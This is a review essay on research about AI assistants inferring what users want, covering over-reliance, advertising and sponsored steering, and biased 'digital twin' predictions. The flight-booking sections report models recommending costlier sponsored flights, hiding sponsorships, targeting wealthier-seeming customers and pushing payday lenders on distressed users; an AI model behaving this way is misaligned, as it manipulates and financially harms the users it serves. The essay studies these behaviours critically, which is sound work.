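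These rates are rough. The researchers checked the ratings against human ones and found more than 95% of them within one level of the human's choice. That test is lenient, because two people choosing among four levels at random would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. The definition also rests on the normative assumption that people are better off making value-laden choices themselves. Someone who hates writing and asks for a complete birthday message to her aunt might be well served by getting one. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, which is another reason to treat their figures as a measure of risk.

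They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The higher approval is only an association, so it can't establish that users reward the assistant for taking over their judgment. Nobody recorded how the same user would have rated a less directive answer to the same question. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so it may have been for a kind tone or a useful fact. People who bring their troubles to an assistant may also be more inclined to thank it. The pattern held across topics, so the choice of topic probably doesn't explain it, but differences between people who discuss the same topic still could. The higher approval also doesn't show that these conversations were bad for users, since some may have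 wanted a firm answer and benefited from getting one.

Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on what Claude said, either by sending a message it wrote or by adopting a judgment that wasn't theirs. This fits the shopping experiment, but the finding is partly circular. One of the signs the researchers looked for was regret, as when users wrote "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent, and people who say they regret taking advice will naturally rate it poorly.

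Users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave more thumbs-up than average, which is a problem for any method that relies on hindsight. A shopper finds out that the television lacks 8K. But if Claude has helped convince a user that her colleagues are spying on her, she may take each new event as further proof, and waiting longer before asking for her rating would not help.

Training on such ratings could push an assistant towards taking over people's decisions. To test this, Sharma and colleagues took a model that scores answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking answers this way didn't reduce the share that were disempowering, or raise it much.

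Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of rated conversations may have changed. As models make fewer basic errors, users have fewer to complain about, so personal conversations make up a larger share of what they rate.

### What people think of their own chat logs

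Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked users what they thought of their own behaviour, which Sharma and colleagues couldn't do. They built a tool that analyses a person's ChatGPT or Claude history and shows that person the results. In all, 52 people used it on about 140,000 messages. The researchers received only the labels, dates and totals, not the conversations.

The researchers distinguished requests for a verdict from requests for help with thinking. Users request a verdict when they ask "Does this text mean that she is upset?" or what their fitness goals should be. When they ask for a few ways to read the text, or how people usually choose fitness goals, they keep the judgment for themselves. A language model sorted the messages into nine categories, and its labels matched those of two human experts 72% and 74% of the time.

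Before seeing the results, participants ranked the researchers' eight types of AI use by how often they did each. Only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most frequent use. When a verdict-seeking use was among someone's top three in the logs, they ranked it in their bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. Asking the assistant to make a decision ranked third in people's own estimates but first in the logs.

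Some of this mismatch may be because participants understood the categories differently. But 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate after seeing it, and 35 expressed surprise. One had not expected to be asking what to think or do in 66% of cases, and another felt "a little gross".

Such discomfort was common but far from universal. Overall, 23 people said they used AI more than they would like, 4 said less than they would like and 25 said about the right amount. Asked an open question about what they would change, 19 said they intended to ask for fewer verdicts, but 7 wanted to use AI more and 6 planned no change. Only 6 preferred an assistant that leaned towards telling them what to do, while 22 preferred one that leaned towards helping them reach their own conclusion and 24 wanted an equal balance.

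People gave these answers just after reading a report that sorted their messages into "tell me what to think or do" and "help me work it out myself", and the first label sounds less flattering. The researchers didn't check whether anyone changed their habits. All the participants had said beforehand that they used AI for personal matters, and only 52 of the 139 who qualified finished the study. Still, a thumbs-up could hardly have revealed this dissatisfaction, because people were reacting to a pattern across years of messages, and each AI response may have seemed fine at the time.

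It is less clear why people ask for verdicts so often. Flattering assistants may encourage it, but agreement can't be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues tested this with logs from an experiment in which 1,015 people talked regularly for three weeks to an assistant that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or one that did neither. Requests for verdicts made up 5.4% of messages to the agreeable assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one, and 4.4% to the balanced one. Perhaps people are more inclined to ask for an assistant's opinion when it takes a firm position, whether it agrees with them or challenges them.

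People's expectations of AI may also matter. In another experiment, 520 people discussed a personal decision with a chat partner. Those told it was an AI asked for verdicts in 20.0% of their messages, while those told it was another participant did so in 11.1% of theirs. The partner was always an AI, but it had instructions to act like a person when it was presented as one, so its replies may explain part of the difference.

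### Two weeks without an assistant

Researchers can also take the assistant away, as they did with Facebook and Instagram. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop using AI. They randomly assigned half to stop for two weeks and the other half to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and about a fifth had never used AI for social purposes.

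| Effect of the longer break | Standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |

The break had no significant effect on mood or broader psychological wellbeing. In their written answers, 42% of those who stopped for two weeks said their social life had improved, and about as many reported little or no change. Some had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have got from an assistant, such as a recipe.

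Ratings of single answers would miss an effect like this. A good recipe deserves a thumbs-up even if the user would otherwise have phoned her mother for it, and no one asks her to rate the conversation she missed.

However, the evidence for the effect is fairly weak. Zhao and colleagues chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations and found one of 0.1. Based on the p-value, the true effect on loneliness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19. Also, 26% of the people with the one-day break left before the end, compared with 14% of the others. If the lonelier members of the one-day group were more likely to stay, the longer break would look better than it was. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for the uneven dropout, but such adjustments only correct for differences they had measured. Participants also knew how long they had stayed off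 AI, and some may have reported the benefits they expected.

The effect on mood was not significant, but that result is just as uncertain. Two weeks after the break, the estimated improvement was 0.08 standard deviations, slightly more than the effect of leaving Facebook. The Facebook effect was clear among nearly 20,000 people, but the ChatGPT follow-up had 442, too few to distinguish an improvement of this size from zero. Working time was also unchanged, but that doesn't show whether people got as much done without AI.

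The time people spent with ChatGPT each day didn't affect how much the break reduced their loneliness. The reduction was larger for people with older accounts, perhaps because they had built more of their routines around ChatGPT.

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that Claude users' wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with usage records. Time spent on Claude had almost no relation to wellbeing, but people who used it more deliberately tended to be doing better. Young adults reported the steepest drop in how capable they felt.

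No one assigned these people to use Claude deliberately, so cause and effect may be reversed. Someone whose life is in order probably finds it easier to use an assistant deliberately. Only 28% of the original group answered the second survey, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. Even so, the two studies give an operator little reason to treat minutes of use as a sign of either benefit or harm.

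### Why better predictions may not mean better help

Much of this evidence comes from what people say about themselves, and they can be quite wrong about their own choices. In a January 2026 experiment on when people want a writing assistant to offer them a draft, 50 participants made 750 comparisons between described situations. The effort a piece of writing would take influenced their choices most, and its urgency had almost no influence. Yet when they ranked what mattered to them, they put urgency first. A system built on those rankings predicted 57.7% of their choices, worse than even simple baselines, while one built on the pattern of their choices predicted 61.3%.

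This is a good reason not to design an assistant around people's theories of why they make their choices. The advantage is small, though, and since a coin flip would get about half of such comparisons right, neither system predicted the participants' choices well. The choices were also about imagined situations, so the experiment compared two kinds of questionnaire answers more than it compared what people say with what they do. And people who misjudge how much urgency influences them may still know whether they want help with a particular email.

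The experiment also scored both systems by how well they predicted choices, which favors the one that learned from choices. Neither got credit for a draft that helped the participant. Four of the programming learner's last five requests were for finished code. A system that always predicted a request for finished code would have been right 80% of the time, and one that relied on her stated preference and always predicted a request for an explanation would have been right 20% of the time. Those figures don't show which system would leave her better off in a year.

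Sometimes the better forecast leads to better help. If people want drafts most when writing takes the most effort, an assistant that predicts this can save someone hours on an insurance claim. But a student may learn to write through that effort, and the same forecast would lead the assistant to offer her a draft when she most needs the practice.

The shopping experiment measured benefit directly, so it shows what can happen when a company optimises an accurate forecast of the wrong thing. A model that perfectly predicted people's first ratings would have predicted 3.74 for one chatbot and 3.69 for the other. A company choosing by those predictions would have picked the first, even though its customers would have been better off buying nothing.

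## Can an inference about the user end up serving the company that runs the system?

The company in the shopping example would have picked the worse chatbot by accident, because it trusted first ratings. But sometimes a company earns more when its users do worse. For example, a travel site that takes commission from certain airlines gains if its assistant recommends their flights, even when cheaper ones are available.

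An operator can use a system's inferences about users to its own advantage in three main ways. It can instruct the model to favour companies that pay the operator. These instructions usually go in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. The operator can also choose a training target that helps its revenue, such as daily use. Or it can sell the inferences or reuse them, for example to decide which ads a user sees.

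### Why users rarely notice

Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest flight to Mumbai, and the assistant recommends one for $1,300 when another costs $700. She can catch that by checking prices. Now suppose she asks for the flight that would suit her best, and the assistant recommends the $1,300 one because she has seemed tired lately and would appreciate the comfort. That may be a sensible inference from her messages, or the airline may be paying for the recommendation, and she can't tell which from what she sees. The more a system claims to know about a user's real interests, the more easily it can depart from her request and say it is for her own good.

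A user cannot work out a system's aims from behaviour alone, just as a system cannot work out a person's in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The operator's promises may not reveal the system's aims either. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users have no access to the training data, so they can't check whether training has biased the answers towards a product.

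A user's impression of an answer also does little to show whether it serves the company. In an experiment with 179 people, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun et al., 2024) tested a chatbot that inferred each user's demographics, interests and personality from the chat, chose a matching product and worked it into the reply. People rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies with no ads. Even when the chatbot labelled its ads, 49% of participants didn't notice any. Once participants knew about the ads, they called the ads manipulative. An operator that relied on ratings of single answers would have concluded that the hidden ads improved the service.

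A better test is to change which airline pays and keep everything else the same. If the recommendation switches to the airline that is now paying, the traveller's comfort can't be the reason for it.

### The flight-booking experiments

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, ran this kind of test on 23 models from seven families. Each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking site. In the system prompt, the researchers told the model that the site had deals with some airlines and suggested, but did not require, that it prioritise them. A customer then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between two flights, with the sponsored one costing nearly twice as much. The researchers drew the sponsors at random in each trial, so bias towards a particular airline couldn't explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer background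 and reasoning setting (whether the model worked through the problem before answering).

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials. The table shows how often five of the models recommended the sponsored flight in the first experiment, and how often they didn't disclose the sponsorship when they brought up a sponsored flight in the second.

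| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Across all the models, the average rate of non-disclosure was 65%. A model that seldom favours sponsors may still not disclose them. Claude had the lowest rate in the first column and the highest in the second. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, and most of the newer models gave the price, but the wording was biased. Because sponsors were drawn at random, an impartial assistant should describe the sponsored flight more favourably at most half the time, and less often once price is taken into account. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 95% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

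The models also treated customers differently according to how rich they seemed. Nobody stated an income in the main experiment, but the requests contained clues such as the customer's occupation. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for poorer ones. Reasoning widened the gap. It raised the rate for well-off customers by 17.5 percentage points and seemed to lower it for poorer ones, though the decrease was not statistically significant.

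One can see why a system might behave like this. Wu and colleagues model the customer's benefit from a flight as

benefit = value of the flight − price / wealth

An extra $700 is 0.35% of the wealth of someone with $200,000, but 10% of the wealth of someone with $7,000. A system that weighed the customer's loss against the site's gain would therefore favour the sponsor more often when the customer was rich. This is gentler than overcharging everyone equally, but the more expensive flight offered the rich customer nothing extra, so the system would be using its inference about her wealth only to estimate how much the site could take from her. Wu and colleagues worry that people may end up pretending to be poorer to get honest advice.

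Models still recommended the more expensive flight 21.4% of the time when the customer could afford only the cheaper one, and 31.5% of the time when she could afford neither.

The most troubling result involved a customer in serious financial difficulty. This time the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, but only when doing so was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models in this test recommended the lenders in more than 60% of trials. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1%. For most models, requiring that the advertising benefit the user did little to limit it.

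Stronger instructions had mixed effects. The researchers told models to act only for the customer, only for the company, or for both equally. Most models moved in the expected direction, but many still recommended the sponsored flight to some customers even when told to act only for the customer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often under almost every instruction, and often did so more than 90% of the time even under the customer-only instruction. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended it much less often under every instruction.

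The models were partly doing what the operator asked, as a human sales assistant would. But the same suggestion produced a rate of 28% in one model and 83% in another, so a good deal also depends on how the developer trained the model. Two rewordings of the suggestion made no significant difference. The bigger limitation is that the researchers wrote the sponsorship instruction themselves, so their results show what an operator could get from these models with a sentence or two, but not how many operators have tried. The researchers also deliberately made the sponsored flight the worse deal, so the experiment can't show how often a sponsored offer would be a good one.

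### Asking for a comparison table

A customer can't see the system prompt, but she can add instructions of her own. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and tested four short additions to the customer's request. They used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

| What the customer added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
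|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Asking the assistant to be on the customer's side was the least effective request. The customer did much better when she gave it a rule she could check. Much of the table's success probably comes from the second half of the request for a table, which makes price the criterion. A traveller who cares about comfort, or who doesn't know what she cares about, can't give such a simple rule, and she has the most to gain from an assistant that infers her interests. The table also helps only if the model has all the flights. It did in these experiments, but an operator could leave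 out the cheap ones.

The customer's request also had a larger effect than the operator's instruction. A system prompt telling GPT-4o to consider only the customer lowered its rate from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table lowered it to zero.

Maier and colleagues did not try these requests on the payday loans. They argue that comparison would be little help because someone in financial distress cannot shop around. Both OpenAI models mentioned the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, which would count a warning against a lender as a promotion. The researchers read 30 replies and put that error below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to support such a precise estimate, but only a very large error would change the overall result.

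The wealth effect appeared again in all ten open models, which recommended the sponsored flight more often to well-off customers, although the gap was statistically significant on its own for only three. GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations depended far more on the customer's wealth than on the site's commission. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7.

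The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on which language model judged the replies. Three judges classified the same replies from the open models by which flight each recommended, and they put the share recommending the sponsored flight at 47%, 65% and 71%. The effect of asking for a table was nearly the same whichever judge was used.

### Measuring steering in a working assistant

A company that has already launched a travel assistant may not know how much it steers people. Sales figures won't tell it, because a booking that suits the customer and a booking that suits only the company look the same. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, proposes a measurement based on pairs. One language model, told to maximise commission, writes a message recommending a holiday package. A second model plays the traveller and reads either that message or a plain statement of the package's price, commission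 rate and extras. It then scores how well the package seems to fit, how far it trusts the message, how risky the purchase seems and how urgent. A fixed formula turns those scores into a decision:

perceived gain = value − price + budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

The traveller books if the perceived gain reaches a set share of her budget. The formula caps what the message can add or subtract, by default at 5% of the budget.

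Suppose she has $2,000, the package is worth $80 more to her than it costs, and she books only if she perceives a gain of at least $100. The sales message scores 0.6 for fit, 0.4 for trust, 0.2 for risk and 0.3 for urgency. This raises the perceived gain by $44 to $124, so she books. The plain statement scores 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 on the same measures, which raises the perceived gain by only $8 to $88, so she doesn't book. The package and the traveller are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the message.

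Over 143 such pairs, the sales messages raised bookings by 7.69 percentage points when one model played the traveller. The rise was 3.5 points when another model played the traveller, which was not significant, though a larger sample of 270 pairs gave a significant rise of 2.96 points. These figures can't be used to predict what happens on real travel sites, because no humans took part and Liu deliberately chose travellers who were close to the threshold, where a message can change the decision. The method also takes the recommended package as given, so it would not detect an assistant that steers people by choosing which package to describe.

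The comparison is also weak because any warm, well-written message might sell more than a bare list of facts, whatever the writer's motive. A fairer baseline would be a message the same model wrote when told to maximise the traveller's welfare. Liu's simulator includes that setting, but the comparison didn't use it. The design is still useful because a company could run it on its own assistant without guessing at the assistant's motives.

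In two experiments summarised by Liu, Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 people choose e-books, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. People who used ordinary search picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, close to chance. Those who used a language model picked one 61.2% of the time, and most didn't notice the steering.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of ads below ChatGPT's answers for US users on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* notes that ChatGPT's more expensive plans remain free of ads.

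ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer reach*, and passed $1 billion by the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts it at $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November. It was $2 billion before the holidays, so some of that rise may not last. By October, ChatGPT had more than 100,000 advertisers, in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

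OpenAI's advertising principles, as listed by Storyboard18, would forbid what the flight-booking models did. They include keeping answers independent of ads, keeping conversations private and putting long-term value to users ahead of short-term revenue. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which found that ChatGPT shows ads separately, below the generated text. This supports the promise of independent answers as far as an outsider can check it, but doesn't rule out subtler influence on the answers. Testing for that would require changing the advertisers while keeping the questions the same.

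In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. This is mildly reassuring about ads that people can see. Steady trust would be weak evidence about ads that people can't recognise, though, because Tang and colleagues' participants were happiest with the ads they hadn't recognised.

An assistant may also pass on advertising that its operator never sold. Assistants increasingly call outside tools to search or shop, and some of those tools return paid results. Pouryousef and colleagues queried such tools in November 2026 and found signs of advertising on only 0.57% of the public servers that answered, but just 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they collected were explicitly labeled. The model receives the ad as ordinary text and its output determines what the user sees, so even an assistant designed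 to serve the user might recommend a paid result without any sign that someone paid for it.

### Reusing what users reveal

An operator can keep its answers independent of advertisers and still profit from what it infers. Ji, Xu and Feng note in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI uses the context of a conversation to match ads to it, and that Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps. An accurate inference that someone is short of money could help an assistant suggest a cheaper recipe, but it could also help a lender find a customer.

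Reusing personal information can also harm the original service. A business owner who wants advice on her finances may leave out embarrassing details if she thinks they will affect the ads she sees, and the advice will be worse as a result. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation.

### Training for daily use

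A company can gain from habits its users might not want even if it has no advertisers, because subscribers who use a product every day are more likely to keep paying for it. If the company trains or redesigns its assistant to increase daily use, it may also come to treat that use as proof that the assistant is good for people.

404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* quotes a leaked three-phase plan for Scout, a Microsoft assistant that can send emails and edit calendars for its user. The first phase is "Make people addicted". Its text, which appears in 404 Media's *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI*, describes building tools that make people "depend on it daily". According to the document, two Microsoft executives, one of them the head of Scout, wrote it with AI, and a human checked every sentence.

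Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, rejected the plan in a message to staff. He wrote that "this is absolutely a non goal" and that the company was doing "the exact opposite". He also suggested that whoever was writing and leaking such things might want to work elsewhere. A spokesperson said that Scout was meant to give people time back.

The document is evidence of how the people in charge of a product described their aims, but not of how Microsoft trained anything. They may have meant only the kind of dependence people have on email or their glasses. But usage figures would look much the same whether the dependence was of that kind or a harmful one. In the two-self model of a feed, sessions got longer both when the items got better and when they got harder to resist. To find out whether Scout was giving people time back, Microsoft would have to measure how much time it saved them.

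### The case for operators

Computing costs money, and many users would rather not pay for it. OpenAI says in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. Users who dislike the ads can pay for a more expensive plan or accept fewer free messages. Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust* cites research in which roughly four in five users were willing to accept ads in return for free access.

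A relevant offer can also be useful to the user. Someone who asks to book a particular airline may not know that another flies the same route for half the price, and she would presumably be glad to hear of it even if the second airline had paid for the mention. An assistant that knows her well could leave out offers that are no use to her. An operator that wants her to come back has a reason to do this, and Wu and colleagues accept that a platform's survival often depends on its users having a good experience. The need to keep users restrains a company most when they can discover that they did badly, as the shoppers whose televisions lacked 8K could. A traveller who never sees the cheaper flight won't discover that she overpaid.

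Ji and colleagues use a mathematical model of a single company that sells several plans to work out who gains and who loses from advertising. Without ads, the company can't profitably offer anything useful to the people who would pay least. Advertising revenue can make it profitable to serve some of them. But users of the partly ad-supported plans in the middle lose, and so do subscribers who see no ads. Suppose a subscriber values the ad-free plan at $40 a month and a $15 middle plan at $25. The middle plan would leave her $10 better off, so the company can charge her at most $30 for the ad-free one. If ads reduce the middle plan's value to her to $20, it would leave her only $5 better off, and the company can charge $35 for the same ad-free service.

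In some versions of the model, users as a whole do better under a moderate limit on advertising than under either a ban or no limit. That is a reasonable argument against banning ads in assistants outright. But it applies better to an ad below the answer than to a hidden preference within it, because users in the model know how good each plan is when they choose one. A traveller who doesn't know that her assistant favours certain airlines can't take that into account when deciding whether the free plan is worth it.

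## Does the inference reflect the model's own biases?

An assistant can misjudge what its user wants even when its operator has nothing to sell. Suppose a retired farmer asks an assistant to book him dinner on Friday. It might rely on a group average and pick a quiet pub with an early sitting, because people his age often like that. It might apply its own default values and pick somewhere that serves a lot of vegetables, because its training left it favouring healthy food. Or it might mistake a habit for a wish and pick the burger place he goes to whenever he is too tired to cook, though he would like to go there less.

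### How an accurate average can fail a minority

Suppose 80% of users prefer A and 20% prefer B. A system that always predicts A is right for 80% of users and wrong for everyone who prefers B. Predicting A for a random 80% of users and B for the rest would be right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would have little reason to change the system.

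Some evidence about the individual may not change the prediction either. Say a user does something that 70% of people who prefer B do, but only 30% of people who prefer A. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she prefers B rises from 20% to

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 37%

A system built to be right as often as possible should still predict A. With these starting figures, it would need a clue more than 80% reliable before it predicted B for anyone. So people with unusual tastes have to reveal more about themselves than others do before a system serves them well, even if nobody involved is prejudiced.

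### How well digital twins know their person

Researchers have tested how much better a model can do than predicting the average person's answers when it knows a great deal about someone. They build a *digital twin* from one person's real answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the twin's task as answering new questions as that person would. Often this just means giving a language model the old answers along with the new question. Companies mostly want twins as cheap survey respondents, but an assistant makes much the same kind of prediction when it acts on a guess about what its user would say.

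The largest tests use *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a data set of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first digital twins made from it predicted held-back answers with 71.7% accuracy. That is about 88% as accurate as predicting people's later answers from their own earlier ones.

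The twins seem to be a good likeness, but the first tests didn't compare them with a model that knew less. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and put the same questions to the twins. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the two answers divided by the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when its person answers 5 scores 0.83.

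| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of a person's answers about their character and habits made a model almost no more accurate than it was with facts such as age, income and political party. The extra answers did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. But a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

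The two measures can diverge because twins can rank people correctly even when every predicted rating is wrong. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins rank the two people correctly. That ranking could help a company decide which users to offer a feature to, but it is less helpful to an assistant that has to decide what one user wants.

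Twins often predict groups better than individuals, though not always. In the 19 studies, the average twin answer was 0.35 standard deviations from the average human one, roughly as good as a poll of ten people. Wang and colleagues found that twins can reproduce the average effect of an experiment while revealing little about which people differ from the average. Shuffling a set of perfect predictions so that each person gets someone else's, for example, would leave every group average correct but make the predictions useless for serving anyone in particular. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality tests, where many models kept their average error low by staying close to typical scores.

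The most favourable evidence comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, which built twins from interviews, surveys or both. Twins given both were 86% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers two weeks later, compared with 74% for twins given only demographics. The twins given both also had smaller gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups. Personal information clearly helped more here than in the 19 studies.

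One possible reason is that the new questions overlapped more with what the model had already been given. They came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and Peng and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check how much of this the two-hour interviews had already covered. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, also found that relevance matters a good deal. A few closely related answers predicted personality nearly as well as all the data they had. An assistant that has watched someone shop for a year may therefore predict her next purchase well but predict poorly how she would like to hear bad news.

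Newer models haven't yet made much difference in these tests. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no version they tested had a correlation above 0.232. Zhang and Ma tested models as recent as DeepSeek V4-Flash and found accuracies of 68% to 72%, but most correlations for single questions were below 0.30. Neither study included the strongest models now available, which may do better.

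### When the profile replaces the person

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, studied how models arrive at such answers. For each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries, they gave two models 31 facts about the person's country, circumstances and personal values, then had the models answer 15 attitude questions as that person. They also fitted an ordinary statistical formula to the human answers to estimate the typical answer for each profile.

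| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with the actual person's answer | 0.28 | 0.26 | – |
| Variation due to the profile (all human variation = 1) | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

Staying close to the typical answer isn't a fault in itself, because a cautious forecast would do the same, but the last row suggests that the models' forecasts weren't cautious. Profiles explain only 19% of the variation in real people's answers, so a good forecast based on the profile should vary by about that much. The models' answers varied with the profile 2.4 to 3.2 times as much, so on the whole they exaggerated the differences between kinds of people.

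The formula also predicted individuals' answers better than the models did. Using the typical answer as the forecast for each person gave a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.28 and 0.26 for the models. The formula had an advantage because it was fitted to other people's answers to the same questions, but the 31 facts still contained more information about these people than the models used.

GPT-5-mini's answers were no more tentative when it had less information. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three facts it relied on most, the share of people to whom it assigned its most common answer rose from 45% to 55%. The model then relied most on education to infer how interested someone was in politics. Running it again wouldn't show that it was guessing either, because its repeated answers for one profile varied only 12% as much as the answers of real people who share a profile. A user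 who sees a firm answer can't tell that the system had almost no relevant information about her.

Stereotypes can also affect a system's decisions without appearing in its answers to questions about groups. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, had six models, including GPT-4o, invent characters of a given gender, race or political ideology and then make decisions as those characters, such as whether to leave home before a possible flood and whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber. When asked directly which group was more likely to make a given choice, the more advanced models showed less bias than older ones. But their characters' decisions differed significantly between groups in nearly every test, and these differences were larger than in the older models. The differences were mostly in the same direction as those in studies of real people, but much larger.

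These models are old, and stereotypes could enter at two points, since each model both wrote and played the characters. The exaggeration still matches what Suchecki and Florès found with newer models and real people's profiles. Such guesses can also cost users money, as when the flight-booking models recommended more expensive flights to customers who seemed wealthy.

Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people whose politics or religious attendance were far from moderate. The example with A and B suggests why twins would be less accurate for people far from the average, but it doesn't explain the effect of education and income. That effect may arise because poorer and less educated people wrote less of the text that models learn from.

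### When the model's own values fill the gap

A model's own biases affect what it infers about a person it doesn't fully know. In the 19 studies, the twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they represented, considered targeted advertising less of an intrusion on their privacy, and were more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. An assistant with the same biases might assume its user doesn't mind an app tracking her.

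Giving the model several hundred of a person's answers did not remove this influence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.25 from those of the people they imitated, but by only 0.18 from those the same model gave with no personal information.

The model's answer may also be more sensible than the person's. Zhang and Ma gave twins a vaccination problem that tests for *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from doing nothing. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins did, depending on the model. A twin that leaves out a person's reluctance doesn't show what she would prefer after reflection, because she might still refuse for reasons the model doesn't account for.

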